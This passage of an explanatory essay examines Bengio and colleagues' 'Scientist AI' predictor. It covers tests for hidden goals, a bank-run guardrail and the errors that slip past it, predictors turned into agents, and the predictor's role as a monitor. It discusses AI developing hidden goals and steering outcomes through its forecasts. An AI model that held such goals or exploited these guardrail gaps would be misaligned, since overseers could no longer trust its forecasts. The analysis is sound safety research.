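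Outsiders would have difficulty checking a predictor for consequence-invariance. To show a violation, a tester has to find a reshuffle that preserves the prior over every possible world and still changes the predictor's answers. The paper presents the property as a specification, not a practical test. An auditor could more easily inspect the training code for signals that depend on deployment, but this wouldn't reveal a goal that arose by accident. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal would have to show up either in the predictor's stated explanations or in a coordinated pattern of errors, which they argue is rare. They accept that some of what a network represents may never appear in words.

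Getting accurate answers to the "what if" questions is a more immediate problem, which Fornasiere and colleagues describe as open. The bank run shows how much this accuracy matters. Suppose the predictor overestimates the chance of a run by six percentage points after every possible forecast. The true chance is never more than 5.4 points below the forecast, so all three fixed points disappear from the predictor's answers. The only forecast that looks consistent is that a run is certain. The guardrail should withhold that forecast, because the predictor would estimate a much lower risk if the newspaper printed nothing.

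A different mistake would get past the guardrail. Suppose the predictor wrongly puts the chance of a run at 90% whatever the newspaper prints, as if depositors ignored it. The scaffold then finds one consistent forecast, 90%. The guardrail compares the predicted risk of a run with and without publication, finds no difference and lets the forecast through. Depositors read it, and the actual chance of a run rises from 30% to 90%. The forecast is now correct, so the predictor's record would seem to confirm the false assumption that depositors ignore the newspaper. The safety bound doesn't cover this case because the error doesn't come from a hidden goal.

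Bengio and colleagues propose two sources of evidence about such questions. Developers could create small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and add the results to the dataset. The predictor should also assume that the causal laws behind future events already operated in the past, so it could learn about reactions to its own forecasts from reactions to older ones. This inference is reasonable for a forecast that resembles earlier ones, but depositors may react differently to the first widely trusted AI than to a newspaper columnist. Withholding a few forecasts at random, as a counterfactual oracle does, would provide direct evidence about what happens when no forecast is released.

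### When predictions become moves

Another objection is that the difference between a predictor and an agent lies in how people use the outputs. Suppose a program uses the predictor to estimate White's chance of winning after each legal chess move, then plays the move with the highest estimate. The program plays to win, although the predictor only estimates probabilities. Fornasiere and colleagues count a chess engine as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but a critic can point out that the same network would count as a classifier or a player depending on how people use its output.

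Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around the predictor may be an agent, but they claim its goal is then in the surrounding code, where people can see it. Changing "highest" to "lowest" in the chess program would make it play to lose, but an honest predictor would give the same answers as before. A predictor that wanted White to win would have a reason to change its answers. This difference is real, but it doesn't make an equivalent program in finance or war safe, and the safety bound doesn't apply to such systems. This exclusion is becoming more important because *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists agentic extensions among LawZero's current research.

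*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online critique of the earlier proposal, raises the related worry that someone who asks how to cure cancer might receive a list of steps that includes building an AI agent to do it. In the current design, the predictor only rates statements, so the plan would have to come from the user or from a second component that generates hypotheses. The guardrail should withhold the rating if the predictor identifies the plan as dangerous.

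The critique also argues that nobody can learn what causes what from passive data alone, so a system that never acts will understand the world less well than one that acts. A commenter replied that some causal assumptions are easy to come by, such as that causes come before their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The dataset can also include the results of past experiments. But Fornasiere and colleagues confirm that if two theories fit all the data equally well, the Scientist AI averages over them and doesn't look for an experiment to decide between them. For example, if no newspaper has ever announced a 90% chance of a run, the predictor may stay unsure about what would follow such an announcement.

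Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to search databases and run simulations, but only to answer the current question more accurately. They warn that training the predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure to steer that the design is meant to remove. Competitors who train their systems that way may progress faster, and the paper doesn't show by how much.

A later paper, *AI Safety* (2026), treats the Scientist AI as one part of a larger safety system. If an AI agent proposed installing a software patch, for example, the predictor would forecast the consequences, and independent checks and operational controls would supplement its forecast. Independent checks would also help the newspaper, because the guardrail and the forecast rely on the same predictor. If it wrongly predicts that depositors will ignore the news, both will contain the same mistake, which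 a separate estimate of how depositors react could catch.
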